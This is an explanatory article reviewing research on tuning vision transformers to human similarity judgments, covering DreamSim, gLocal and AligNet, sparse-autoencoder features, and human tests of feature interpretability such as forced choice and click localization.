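# Does aligning vision models with human similarity judgments make their features more interpretable?

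## Similarity judgments, features and the expected link between them

Similarity alignment is the degree to which a computer vision model and people agree on which images are alike. "Alignment" here does not refer to values and intentions, as it usually does in AI safety. Researchers measure similarity alignment by giving the model and people the same sets of three images and counting how often their answers match. They can increase it by training the model further on the human answers. A component inside the model is interpretable if a person can understand it by studying what it responds to. Many researchers have supposed that increasing similarity alignment would make models more interpretable, but direct tests appeared only in 2026.

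### From an image to a similarity judgment

The models in question are vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of square patches. An image 224 pixels on a side gives 196 patches if each is 16 pixels on a side, or 256 if each is 14. The network turns each patch into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the commonly used "base" size, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, every patch's vector takes in information from the others, so the final vector for a patch of lizard skin also contains information about the leaf beside it. Most uses need a single vector for the whole image, called the embedding. Designers get it either by averaging the patch vectors or by adding an extra vector, the CLS token, which gathers information from all the patches.

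Researchers can measure how similar two images are to a model by comparing their embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) set out the standard procedure for three images in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*: compute the similarity of each pair, find the most similar pair, and take the remaining image as the model's odd one out.

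Suppose the images show a lizard, a dog and a fern, and a model gives these (invented) cosine similarities:

- lizard and fern: 0.62
- lizard and dog: 0.41
- dog and fern: 0.18

The closest pair is lizard and fern, so the model's odd one out is the dog. Most people would pick the fern, so the model gets this triplet wrong. Training requires a smoother measure than right or wrong, so Muttenthaler and colleagues convert the similarities into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. This gives 0.41 for lizard and fern, 0.33 for lizard and dog, and 0.26 for dog and fern. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the pair that people chose, here 0.33 for lizard and dog. Reducing the loss makes that pair more similar relative to the other two. In another version of the task, one image serves as a reference and people say which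 of the other two is closer to it. The model's answer is the image with the smaller cosine distance (one minus the similarity) to the reference.

Five kinds of transformer model recur in this literature, and they differ mainly in their training. A supervised vision transformer (ViT) learns to assign human-made category labels to photographs, typically the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. DINOv2, from Meta, is self-supervised, meaning it learns from images alone. Its successor, DINOv3, has a larger training run and an objective that explicitly favours spatially local features. CLIP, from OpenAI, learns from pairs of images and captions by pulling each image's embedding towards that of its own caption. SigLIP, from Google, learns from the same kind of data, but its loss function scores each image-caption pairing separately.

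### Fine-grained and coarse-grained similarity

A model can agree with people about similarity at one level of detail and disagree at another. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) separates fine-grained similarity, such as how alike two species of butterfly are, from coarse-grained similarity, such as whether a buffalo is closer to a spider or to grass. Answering the second question requires sorting things into broad kinds, because a buffalo looks nothing like a spider even though both are animals.

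Ordinary training does little to make a model get the coarse level right. As Muttenthaler and colleagues pointed out in 2023, a classifier has to keep its classes separable but can arrange them in any way. Its objective doesn't reward placing tabby cats nearer to other cats than to raccoons. Training on matched pairs has the same gap, since once two clusters are far enough apart, their exact positions hardly affect the loss.

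*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports that a supervised ViT placed lizard images close to some plants and fruits because they shared texture, colour or background. The study also collected human judgments at several levels of abstraction. On coarse-grained triplets, the ViT agreed with people 36 percent of the time, where chance is 33 percent. DINOv2 did best of the untuned models, with 57 percent, while individual people matched the majority of the others 62 percent of the time. On fine-grained triplets, most untuned models scored between 46 and 58 percent, also below the human figure of 66 percent, but the worst failures were on the coarse-grained triplets.

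The boundary between the levels is a matter of convention. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned models on triplets whose images share roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, shape, colour or the number of objects. They call judgments about these triplets "mid-level" to distinguish them from judgments about blur or compression artefacts. Colin and colleagues class the same dataset as fine-grained, which is the term used here.

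### Features, neurons and sparse autoencoders

Embeddings show that the model places two images close together, but not why. To find out, researchers look for features, which are directions in activation space that respond to a visual pattern such as fur, a wheel rim or a horizon. The obvious candidates are individual neurons, each of which is one of the 768 numbers in the vector. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond in several unrelated contexts.

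The common explanation is superposition. A network can use more features than it has neurons, so it represents them as directions that are not all at right angles. In a toy network with two neurons and three features, fur might lie along the first neuron's axis, wheels along the second's, and water along the diagonal between them. The first neuron then fires for fur and water, and the second for wheels and water, so neither has a single meaning. This works for the network as long as the three features seldom appear in the same image patch, but it makes individual neurons hard for a person to interpret.

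A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo this packing. It takes one activation vector e and rewrites it in two steps:

- encode: z = TopK(W(e − b) + c)
- decode: ê = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The encoder multiplies the vector e by a learned matrix W (b and c are learned offsets) and produces m scores, where m is much larger than the length of e. The top-K step keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then multiplies each direction in a learned dictionary, d₁ to dₘ, by its score and adds up the results. Training adjusts W, the offsets and the dictionary to make the reconstruction ê as close as possible to e. Because only K directions can contribute to any one reconstruction, it helps if each stands for something that recurs by itself, so a direction meaning "water" is more useful than one meaning "fur or water".

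In their six-model comparison, Colin and colleagues used a dictionary ten times as long as the vector, or 7,680 features for a base-size model, and allowed 38 of them to be active at once. They trained on every patch of about 1.28 million ImageNet images, or about 250 million vectors for a model with 196 patches per image. Because they worked on patches, one can see which parts of an image make each feature fire.

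The result is a useful approximation. Their SAEs accounted for between 71 and 90 percent of the variance in the activations, depending on the model. When they trained a second SAE from a different random start, between 50 and 84 percent of the original features had a reasonably close counterpart in the new dictionary, so some of what an SAE finds depends on the run. Sparsity also does not guarantee that people will understand the features, so this has to be tested with people. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the properties SAE designers usually optimise (a large dictionary, few active entries, directions nearly at right angles) may be necessary for human interpretability but are not sufficient.

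### The expectation

The informal argument for similarity alignment is that a model that groups images as people do should rely on features that people would recognise. To group the lizard with the dog rather than the fern, for example, a model must register something the two animals share and the fern lacks, and people have a concept for that. Tuning may also help by suppressing variation that people are insensitive to, such as image distortions and fine texture, as Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) expected in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*. Features that track such variation are presumably hard to interpret.

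Colin, Oliver and Serre say alignment research commonly assumes that closeness to human perception yields more human-like features, which in turn yield more interpretable representations. They attribute this assumption to three earlier papers, whose wording varies considerably in strength.

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) made the oldest and boldest claim discussed here, that networks which recognise objects in a more human way would "resolve the problems with predictability and interpretability" found in existing ones. However, instead of using similarity judgments, they trained networks so that the image regions driving a classification matched the regions that players of an online game had marked as important. For one vision transformer, this raised agreement with the human maps from 29 to 73 percent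 of the agreement between people. They tested accuracy and human likeness, but not whether anyone understood the resulting networks better.

Sundaram and colleagues mention interpretability in passing, crediting the 2023 work of Muttenthaler and colleagues with increasing it. That earlier paper lists its contributions as a tuning method, the method's agreement with human judgments, and gains in few-shot learning and anomaly detection. Sundaram and colleagues evaluated tasks such as counting and depth estimation, and left the mechanism inside the tuned models to future work. In the abstract and closing summary of their 2024 paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues express hope for "more robust, interpretable, and human-aligned" systems. They report experiments on robustness and human alignment, but present interpretability as something the method may lead to. Hernández-Cámara (2025) expressed a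 similar expectation in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans*, calling an understanding of what shapes perceptual alignment crucial for building more interpretable models.

In an appendix to their workshop paper, Colin and colleagues object that this line of work has used better prediction of human similarity judgments as a proxy for interpretability, with little direct evidence that people understand the aligned models' features. Only Fel and colleagues claim the link outright, and "proxy" is perhaps too strong for a paper where the link is only a hope. The objection still holds, though, because none of these papers tested the link on people.

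### Why the inference is not automatic

The losses that tune a model to similarity judgments depend only on the similarities between images. Many different sets of embeddings produce the same similarities, and the simplest way to get from one to another is a rotation. If R is a rotation, the dot product of Rx and Ry equals the dot product of x and y. Rotating every embedding by R therefore changes the values on each axis but preserves all lengths, distances and cosine similarities, and the answer to every triplet.

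Two dimensions are enough to show this. Let the first axis stand for "animal" and the second for "green", and rotate the plane by 45 degrees:

| Image | Animal axis | Green axis | First axis after rotation | Second axis after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fern | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Lizard | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.99 |

Rotating the axes doesn't change the similarities, which are 0.8 between the lizard and the dog, 0.6 between the lizard and the fern, and 0 between the dog and the fern. The fern is therefore the odd one out both before and after the rotation. But the original axes have names, whereas the second rotated axis responds to all three images, most strongly to the lizard, and a person looking at the images that activate it most would struggle to say what it represents. A model could therefore get a perfect score on similarity judgments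 with either set of axes.

In practice, tuning methods limit how far the space can rotate. The 2023 method of Muttenthaler and colleagues applies a linear transformation to the embeddings and penalises departures from a plain rescaling. Their 2024 method penalises changes to the network's original weights. These penalties keep the axes near where they started, which does not make them interpretable if they weren't already.

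A more serious limit is that the argument applies to neurons, whereas SAE features are not tied to the axes. If every activation vector undergoes the same rotation, rotating the SAE's encoder and dictionary to match recovers the same features, which fire on the same patches with the same strength, so a rotation alone cannot make an SAE feature easier or harder to understand.

For SAE features, the link can fail for a different reason, because similarity is measured between whole images while the features fire on individual patches. Suppose the embedding is the average of 196 patch vectors. A feature that fires with strength 196 on one patch and nowhere else contributes the same amount to that average as a feature that fires with strength 1 on every patch. The similarities between images are the same in both cases, though a person could point to the first feature in the image and not to the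 second. If the embedding is a CLS token, it is tied even less closely to any particular patch. Sundaram and colleagues tried a version of their training that also uses the patch vectors, but it averages them over the image before computing any distance.

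## How vision models are tuned to match similarity judgments

Most of the aligned models discussed here come from three methods. DreamSim adds a small number of trainable weights to a network and fits them to human judgments about variations of a single image. gLocal learns a linear transformation of a network's embeddings from human judgments about different kinds of objects. AligNet retrains whole networks on millions of artificial judgments generated by another model, which was itself fitted to human judgments.

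### DreamSim: judgments about variations of one image

In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) wanted a measure of image similarity that would fall between comparing pixels and comparing categories. They found no suitable human judgments, so they built a dataset called NIGHTS. They generated images with Stable Diffusion, using the prompt "An image of a …" filled in with category names from ImageNet and other standard datasets. Each triplet consisted of three images generated from the same prompt. Crowdworkers saw one as the reference and chose which of the other two was more similar to it.

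The team then filtered the triplets to keep judgments that people make quickly and agree on. They started with 100,000 triplets and ran ten rounds of voting, dropping a triplet as soon as two people disagreed about it. They also discarded all answers from the participants, about a fifth of the total, who failed a check question in which one of the options was the reference image itself. The final dataset has 20,019 triplets, each with at least six unanimous votes.

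A model can in principle score 100 percent on NIGHTS, because the dataset contains only triplets on which people agreed. On an unfiltered dataset such as THINGS, people disagree so often that the best possible score is about 67 percent. Scores of 96 percent on NIGHTS and 62 percent on THINGS may therefore be about equally close to the best possible.

The chance levels differ too. Chance is 50 percent on NIGHTS, as Fu and colleagues report, because there are only two candidates. It is 33 percent on odd-one-out tasks, where any of three images could be the answer. Using 33 percent as the baseline for NIGHTS would make weak models look much better than they are. PSNR, an old measure that compares images pixel by pixel, gets 57 percent on NIGHTS, only slightly above chance.

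To tune a model, Fu and colleagues use a hinge loss on the cosine distances between embeddings:

loss = max(0, 0.05 − (distance to the rejected image − distance to the chosen image))

Suppose the reference shows a red teapot with its spout to the left. Version A is a red teapot with its spout to the right, version B is a blue one with its spout to the left, and people chose A. The numbers below are invented:

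| Stage of training | Distance to A (chosen) | Distance to B (rejected) | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Later | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| End | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0 |

At the start, the model rates the wrong image as more similar. In the second row it gives the right answer, but the loss is still positive because the difference is smaller than the margin of 0.05. Once the difference exceeds the margin, the triplet no longer affects training.

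Fu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices. At the rank they used, 16, the two thin matrices for a 768-by-768 weight matrix have 24,576 entries in total, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. Overall, they trained about 0.67 percent as many parameters as the model has. This gave better agreement with people than training all the weights, and much better agreement than freezing the network and training a small extra network (an MLP) on its embeddings.

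| Model | Untuned | Small network on top | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 82.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| CLIP | 83.1 | 87.3 | 93.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6 | 89.9 | 95.5 |
| DINO | 90.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 |
| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined | 90.8 | 93.4 | 96.2 |

Each figure is the percentage of NIGHTS test triplets on which the model's choice matched people's. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images, OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, and DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2. The last row is for an ensemble that joins the embeddings of three models end to end. Its LoRA version is the metric Fu and colleagues named DreamSim.

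Replacing the foreground with noise changed DreamSim's decisions more than replacing the background did, and removing the reference image's colour changed them more than mirroring it. On ordinary photographs, colour similarity predicted 58 percent of DreamSim's choices, against 56 percent for DINO and 54 percent for OpenCLIP. Tuning therefore made the models somewhat more sensitive to colour, but they were still less sensitive to it than older metrics that compare images patch by patch.

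Tuning on NIGHTS improved most models' agreement with people about blur, noise and similar distortions, which Fu and colleagues measured on a dataset called BAPPS. But it reduced the models' agreement with people on THINGS, where the judgments are coarse-grained. Fu and colleagues attribute this reduction to the quick judgments in NIGHTS, which reflect appearance more than category.

Tuning can also leave a model sensitive to image changes that people ignore. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that DreamSim's accuracy on NIGHTS fell from 96.2 percent to 0.5 percent when images were given small pixel changes chosen to mislead it. This is far below chance because the changes are designed to reverse the model's answers. A CLIP model that was adversarially trained before being tuned with LoRA scored 95.3 percent on clean images and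 85.6 percent under the same kind of attack. Two models can therefore agree with people almost equally often on ordinary images while relying on very different information.

### gLocal: judgments about different objects

The second approach comes from an older idea in psychology that people weigh some properties more heavily than others when they compare things. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) applied this idea to networks by keeping a network's features fixed and learning a weight for each, so that the weighted similarities matched human ones. gLocal, the 2023 method of Muttenthaler and colleagues, replaces the individual weights with a full matrix W and an offset b. An image's new embedding is Wx + b, where x is the old one. For embeddings of 768 numbers, W and b together contain 590,592 learned values.

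The training data come from THINGS, a collection of images of objects. In total, 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices, each time picking the odd one out of three images. The images covered 1,854 objects, with one image per object. Each set of three was chosen at random, so a typical set might contain an aeroplane, an elephant and a football. Fine detail seldom helps people choose between such different objects, so their choices mostly reflect broad categories. The alignment part of the loss is calculated as in the earlier example of the lizard, the dog and the fern.

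This loss rearranges the space drastically when it is combined only with a general penalty on large weights. Muttenthaler and colleagues found the nearest neighbour of each of 50,000 ImageNet images in the embeddings of a large CLIP model. After this "naive" transformation, only 12.2 percent of the images kept the same nearest neighbour. The human choices contain almost no information about how two breeds of dog differ, so nothing in the loss preserves that distinction.

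gLocal adds two safeguards. One is the penalty that keeps W close to a plain rescaling. The other is a local loss, which works on ImageNet images and needs no human labels. For each image, it turns the similarities to all other images into probabilities, once with the original embeddings and once with the transformed ones, and penalises the difference between the two sets. Before exponentiating, it divides the similarities by a number called the temperature. A low temperature gives close neighbours nearly all the probability.

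Suppose a photograph of a tabby cat has original similarities of 0.8 to a Siamese cat, 0.7 to a raccoon and 0.1 to a truck, and the temperature is 0.1 (these numbers are also invented). The probabilities are then 0.73, 0.27 and less than 0.001. The local loss, a cross-entropy, starts at 0.587, its lowest possible value here. If the transformation lowers the truck's similarity to −0.3, the loss rises only to 0.589. If it swaps the similarities of the Siamese cat and the raccoon, the loss rises to 1.05. The transformation can therefore move trucks and cats apart almost freely, but the loss heavily penalises reordering the cat's close neighbours.

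The full objective is a weighted sum:

(1 − α) × alignment loss + α × local loss + λ × (squared distance of W from a rescaling)

Here α sets the balance between human agreement and local structure, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With both the penalty and the local loss, 76.3 percent of images kept their nearest neighbour. With the penalty alone, 73.7 percent did, so most of the effect comes from keeping W near a rescaling. The broad arrangement of images still changed. The ten strongest directions of variation in the gLocal embeddings resembled those of the naive transformation, while the remaining directions stayed closer to the original. gLocal agreed with people only marginally less often than the naive version. It also improved few-shot learning (classification from a handful of examples) and anomaly detection, which the naive version made worse.

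gLocal has a limitation that matters for interpretability. The transformation acts on the finished embedding, and the network that produces the embedding stays exactly as it was. A sparse autoencoder trained on the network's patch vectors would find the same features before and after. Even if gLocal made a model agree perfectly with people, it could not make a feature inside the network easier to understand. At most it could change the directions a person would examine in the transformed embedding.

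### AligNet: a model that imitates people as the teacher

The human judgments in THINGS cover fewer than two thousand images, which is very few for retraining a whole network. AligNet (Muttenthaler et al., 2024) therefore fits a "teacher" model to the human choices, then uses it to label a much larger collection of images.

The teacher is a large version of SigLIP. Its network stays frozen, and a linear transformation with the same rescaling penalty as gLocal adjusts its embeddings to THINGS. The main novelty at this stage is that the teacher learns to reproduce probabilities instead of individual choices, because a single choice does not show whether the person found the question easy or nearly impossible. The team fitted a statistical model called VICE to all the choices and used it to estimate how likely people were to pick each pair in a triplet. The adjustment raised the teacher's accuracy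 on THINGS from 44.2 to 61.7 percent, close to the ceiling of 66.7 percent.

Next, the team ran the teacher on about 1.28 million ImageNet images and grouped the embeddings into clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, so that most triplets would have a sensible odd one out. For each triplet, they recorded the probabilities the teacher gave to the three possible pairs. No person judged these triplets. The probabilities are extrapolated from human choices about 1,854 object images, so the teacher's errors in predicting human choices pass into the training data.

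Finally, they trained "student" models to match the teacher's probabilities. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Take the untuned model from the earlier example, which gave 0.41 to lizard and fern, 0.33 to lizard and dog, and 0.26 to dog and fern. If the teacher gives the same pairs 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, the loss is

0.15 ln(0.15/0.41) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.33) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.26) ≈ 0.48

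The loss reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A loss based on a single correct answer would keep pushing the probability for lizard and dog towards 1, whereas this one stops at 0.80, which preserves the teacher's uncertainty. AligNet can change all the student's weights, with a penalty for moving them away from their original values, so unlike gLocal it can alter the features inside a network.

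### Results at each level of similarity

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected the Levels dataset from 473 people, using the odd-one-out task at three levels. Coarse-grained triplets contain images from three different categories, fine-grained triplets contain three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets contain two images from one category and a third from another. The table gives the range across models, in percent. The last column shows how often an individual person agreed with the majority of the others.

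| Level | Before AligNet | After AligNet | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 36.1 to 57.4 | 65.7 to 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine-grained | 46.0 to 62.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 | 65.9 |
| Class boundary | 70.4 to 93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

Scores improved most on coarse-grained triplets, as the team had predicted. DINOv2 rose from 57.4 to 68.6 percent on these, but only from 57.7 to about 62 percent on fine-grained triplets. The published figures contain small inconsistencies that don't affect the main pattern. For example, the text lists the largest supervised ViT as improving slightly on class-boundary triplets, but its reported score fell from 93.67 percent before tuning to 93.24 after.

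The correct answer for each triplet is the majority's choice, and individuals often disagree with it. A model that has learned the average tendency can match the majority more often than a typical person does, so scoring above the human score does not mean that it judges similarity better than people do.

After tuning, the students' uncertainty also more closely matched people's. On coarse-grained triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. In the embedding space, images from the same everyday category moved closer together, and images from different broad categories moved apart. For example, images of lizards moved away from images of plants and towards images of other animals.

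*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares nine AligNet models with their untuned versions. Tuning raised average accuracy on human triplet choices from 48.0 to 57.9 percent. The tuned models were also slightly better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. Universality, a measure of how much a model's representation has in common with those of other models, increased in eight of the nine. This is evidence that tuning changed what the networks represent, but people may still be unable to name an element that many models share.

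AligNet mainly improves coarse-grained agreement with human judgments and helps somewhat with fine-grained agreement, while NIGHTS tuning improves fine-grained agreement but reduces agreement on THINGS. Because of this difference, Colin and colleagues later used THINGS, Levels and NIGHTS as separate measures. Experiments on NIGHTS-tuned models, such as the one in which people were asked to interpret the features of an aligned DINOv2, therefore cannot settle how AligNet affects features.

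### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) extends the same approach to social scenes, using odd-one-out choices about short clips, with 24,096 triplets drawn from 200 training videos. Its loss combines a term for single triplets, as in DreamSim, with a term that compares the model's similarities with a table of human ones. Each entry in the table is how often people judged two videos more similar to each other than to the third in a triplet. The second term gives the model direct information about how the whole collection is arranged, which a triplet loss supplies only indirectly.

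Muttenthaler and colleagues listed as a limitation that AligNet does not account for context. A lizard may seem more similar to a fern when the surrounding images are all of forests, but a fixed embedding gives the two the same similarity in every context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) starts from models already tuned to human judgments and makes the similarity between two images depend on an additional context image. The method is trained on human judgments about ImageNet photographs, with penalties that keep the new similarities close to the ordinary cosine values.

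*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) presents a method that lets users specify in words which aspect of two images to compare. It tunes a model that handles both text and images, using about 22,000 triplets. LoRA is applied only to the language part, because tuning the vision part brought no improvement. As with gLocal, the visual features stay the same, so any gain in agreement with people comes from how later stages use them.

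### Gains and losses on other tasks

If tuning changes what a network represents, its performance on other tasks should change too. To test this, Sundaram and colleagues used LoRA and the DreamSim loss on NIGHTS to tune DINO, DINOv2, CLIP, OpenCLIP, SynCLR (a model trained on generated images) and a combination of three of them. They then compared each tuned model with its original version. The table shows in how many of their comparisons the tuned version did better, counting each dataset and error measure separately.

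| Task | All models | DINOv2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the same garment in another photo | 18 of 18 | 3 of 3 |
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 | 6 of 6 |
| Segmentation (labelling each pixel) | 16 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 | 10 of 18 |
| Classifying natural images | 7 of 42 | 2 of 7 |

Tuning often produced large gains in retrieval and counting. The combined model's first result in the garment task was correct 13.5 percent of the time before tuning and 23.4 percent after. On a benchmark of simple geometric scenes, DINOv2's average counting error fell from 1.18 objects to 0.84. Tuned models also chose better example images for the prompt of a vision-language model, which then classified new images more accurately. Sundaram and colleagues think the counting gains may come from NIGHTS, since many of its triplets vary in the number of objects.

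Only DINO and DINOv2 were tested on segmentation and depth, and tuning helped DINO more consistently, which the overall counts don't show. Tuned DINO did better in all 10 segmentation comparisons and 17 of the 18 depth comparisons, while DINOv2 improved in little more than half. Sundaram and colleagues note that DINOv2's original training had already drawn on several of the test datasets, so further tuning might pull it away from them. Both tasks depend on patch vectors, the same vectors that researchers use to extract features. The mixed results suggest that NIGHTS tuning changes DINOv2's patch vectors without generally improving them. Both tasks also used the version of the tuning that includes averaged patch vectors, so the results may not apply to a DINOv2 tuned on the CLS token alone.

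Tuning on NIGHTS made classification of natural images worse in 35 of 42 comparisons, by as much as 6.2 points for DINOv2. One explanation is that the tuning trains models to attend to pose, colour and layout, which they may need to ignore to tell similar species apart. Images that look alike to people can also belong to different classes.

The effect of tuning depends on which judgments are used. Sundaram and colleagues repeated the training with 13,900 triplets from each of four sources: NIGHTS, BAPPS, THINGS, and artificial triplets with two images from one ImageNet class and one from another. On counting and garment retrieval, NIGHTS helped most, BAPPS and the ImageNet triplets made little difference, and THINGS made performance worse. With NIGHTS tuning, garment retrieval improved quickly but declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above the untuned level.

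AligNet's results differ, even though its human data also come from THINGS. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that when the classifier saw one labelled example of each class, tuning helped in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It multiplied DINOv2's accuracy on a dataset of pet breeds by 2.7. Tuning also improved accuracy on four tests where the training and test images came from different subgroups of a category, and by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that models tend to misclassify.

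The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because both the training and the tests differed. Sundaram and colleagues trained directly on a small sample of THINGS triplets, with no term to protect the existing structure. AligNet used ten million triplets from a far more varied set of images and penalised changes to the weights. In the classification tests, learning from a single example per class works better when similar things already lie close together, while a classifier with many examples depends less on this. Because so much differed at once, the comparison can't show whether AligNet's better results come from the level of the judgments, the amount of data or the penalty.

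### What "interpretable" means in these papers

None of the four papers on DreamSim, gLocal, AligNet and the effects of NIGHTS tuning tested whether people understand individual features. Besides stating the hope described earlier, the AligNet paper uses the word "interpretable" in connection with VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings). There, the word describes dimensions that VICE learns from human choices, separately from the features of any vision network.

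People took part in some of the evaluations. Fu and colleagues asked participants which metric retrieved the most similar images. On one dataset, participants preferred DreamSim's results 36.8 percent of the time and OpenCLIP's 28.7 percent. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected judgments on triplets where an AligNet model and an untuned baseline disagreed, and every participant agreed with the AligNet model more often than with the baseline. Both tests concern a model's answers about whole images, and a participant could agree with all of them without knowing what a particular feature inside the model responds to.

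## How people are tested on whether they understand a feature

Researchers test whether people understand a feature by showing them examples of what makes it fire, then setting a task that should be hard for anyone who hasn't worked out what the examples have in common. For several years the standard task was to choose between two images, but people could partly do this by elimination. Experiments on similarity alignment therefore ask people to click where the feature fires or to describe it in words.

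### The forced-choice test

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test for the inner layers of a network. The network was convolutional, an older design in which each unit applies one learned filter at every position in the image. The participant sees nine images on the right of the screen that strongly activate a unit, and nine on the left that activate it least. Between them are two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the participant is asked to pick the one that also strongly activates the unit. If the images on the right all contain stripes and one of the new photographs shows a zebra, the zebra is a good choice. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

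Participants chose correctly 92 percent of the time when the reference images were photographs, and 82 percent when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. Without reference images, they were close to chance. A second experiment found no significant difference between experts and lay people, which supports the later practice of recruiting participants online. Borowski and colleagues wanted to compare kinds of explanation, and they cautioned that their test did not show how helpful such explanations would be for other purposes, such as comparing different networks.

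Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) then used the test to compare networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. They used the share of correct answers as a unit's interpretability score and assumed a baseline of 50 percent for every model. With photographs as references, all nine models scored around 80 percent, and larger models and training sets did not improve the scores. The scores fell sharply when the two new photographs came from less extreme parts of a unit's range, so the 80 percent figure partly reflects how easy the questions were.

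### Right answers by elimination

A participant can choose correctly by working out what the unit does not respond to. In an example from Colin and colleagues, the images on the left make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector. That is enough to answer correctly, even though it is hard to say what the images on the right have in common.

To measure how much this matters, they repeated the test on two of the nine models, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. These images reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to, so participants should have scored 50 percent. Participants scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 95 percent confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0) and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32 (1,840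 trials, 51.3 to 55.9).

The extra information probably came from the images on the left, which Colin and colleagues had not changed. Borowski's participants scored close to chance when they saw only the two new photographs, and three of them said afterwards that the least activating images were important to their decisions.

Because the baselines differ, raw scores cannot rank the two models. ResNet-50 had the higher score in the 2023 study, but Colin and colleagues point out that the order reverses once each score is measured from its own baseline. The reversal depends on how one makes the correction, however:

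| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the original test | 83% | 80% |
| Correct with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues make the comparison in the third row (they give 27 for ViT-B/32, presumably from unrounded scores). But someone who gets 60 percent right without useful information can improve by only 40 points, while someone who starts at 53.6 percent can improve by 46.4. The last row adjusts for this, as a standard correction for guessing does, and the two models are then practically tied. The control is a good reason not to compare raw scores, but it provides only weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable model.

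### Neurons and dictionary features

Forced-choice experiments also support testing dictionary features instead of neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared the two in ResNet50 and VGG16, an older convolutional network, using 16,835 responses from 481 participants. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned a dictionary of ten directions from the layer's activations on those images. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants answered questions about either the neurons or these directions.

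Participants did better with dictionary directions than with individual neurons, especially in deeper layers. ResNet50 scored as more interpretable than VGG16 only when people judged directions. Its directions were spread over more neurons than VGG16's, a sign of greater superposition, so testing its neurons understates how understandable its features are. If similarity tuning changed the amount of superposition in a model, a test of neurons could show a change in interpretability even if the underlying features were no easier to understand.

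This evidence supports the use of SAEs only by analogy. The dictionaries came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of parts that are never negative, and both networks were convolutional. Keeping the most dominant of ten directions may also have favoured the dictionaries, because neurons were not selected this way. Differences in subject matter between the images could reveal the answers, so the team added a control to reduce this problem.

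### Localizability: clicking where a feature fires

Colin and colleagues introduced the click test in their workshop paper on aligned DINOv2, and the six-model comparison uses it too. Participants study examples of a feature, then click on the place in a new image where they expect the feature to fire. Because they see only one new image, they can't get the answer by ruling out another.

Most of a model's several thousand SAE features matter little for any given image, so the team chose features by their importance to a decision. They trained a linear classifier on top of each frozen model to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A feature's importance for an image is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the class score, which is the rate at which the score changes with the activation, so a feature that activates strongly but doesn't affect the score has an importance of zero. For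 example, if a feature has an activation of 2.0 and the score for "traffic light" rises by 0.3 per unit of activation, its importance is 0.6.

The 1,000 classes belong to 559 broader ones, and the team drew one image at random from each of these. For every image, they took the three features most important to each model's decision, which gives 1,677 trials per model. In the six-model comparison, they excluded features that fire on more than 10 percent of patches. The images were the same for all models, but some features were important for several images, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for the base-size supervised ViT.

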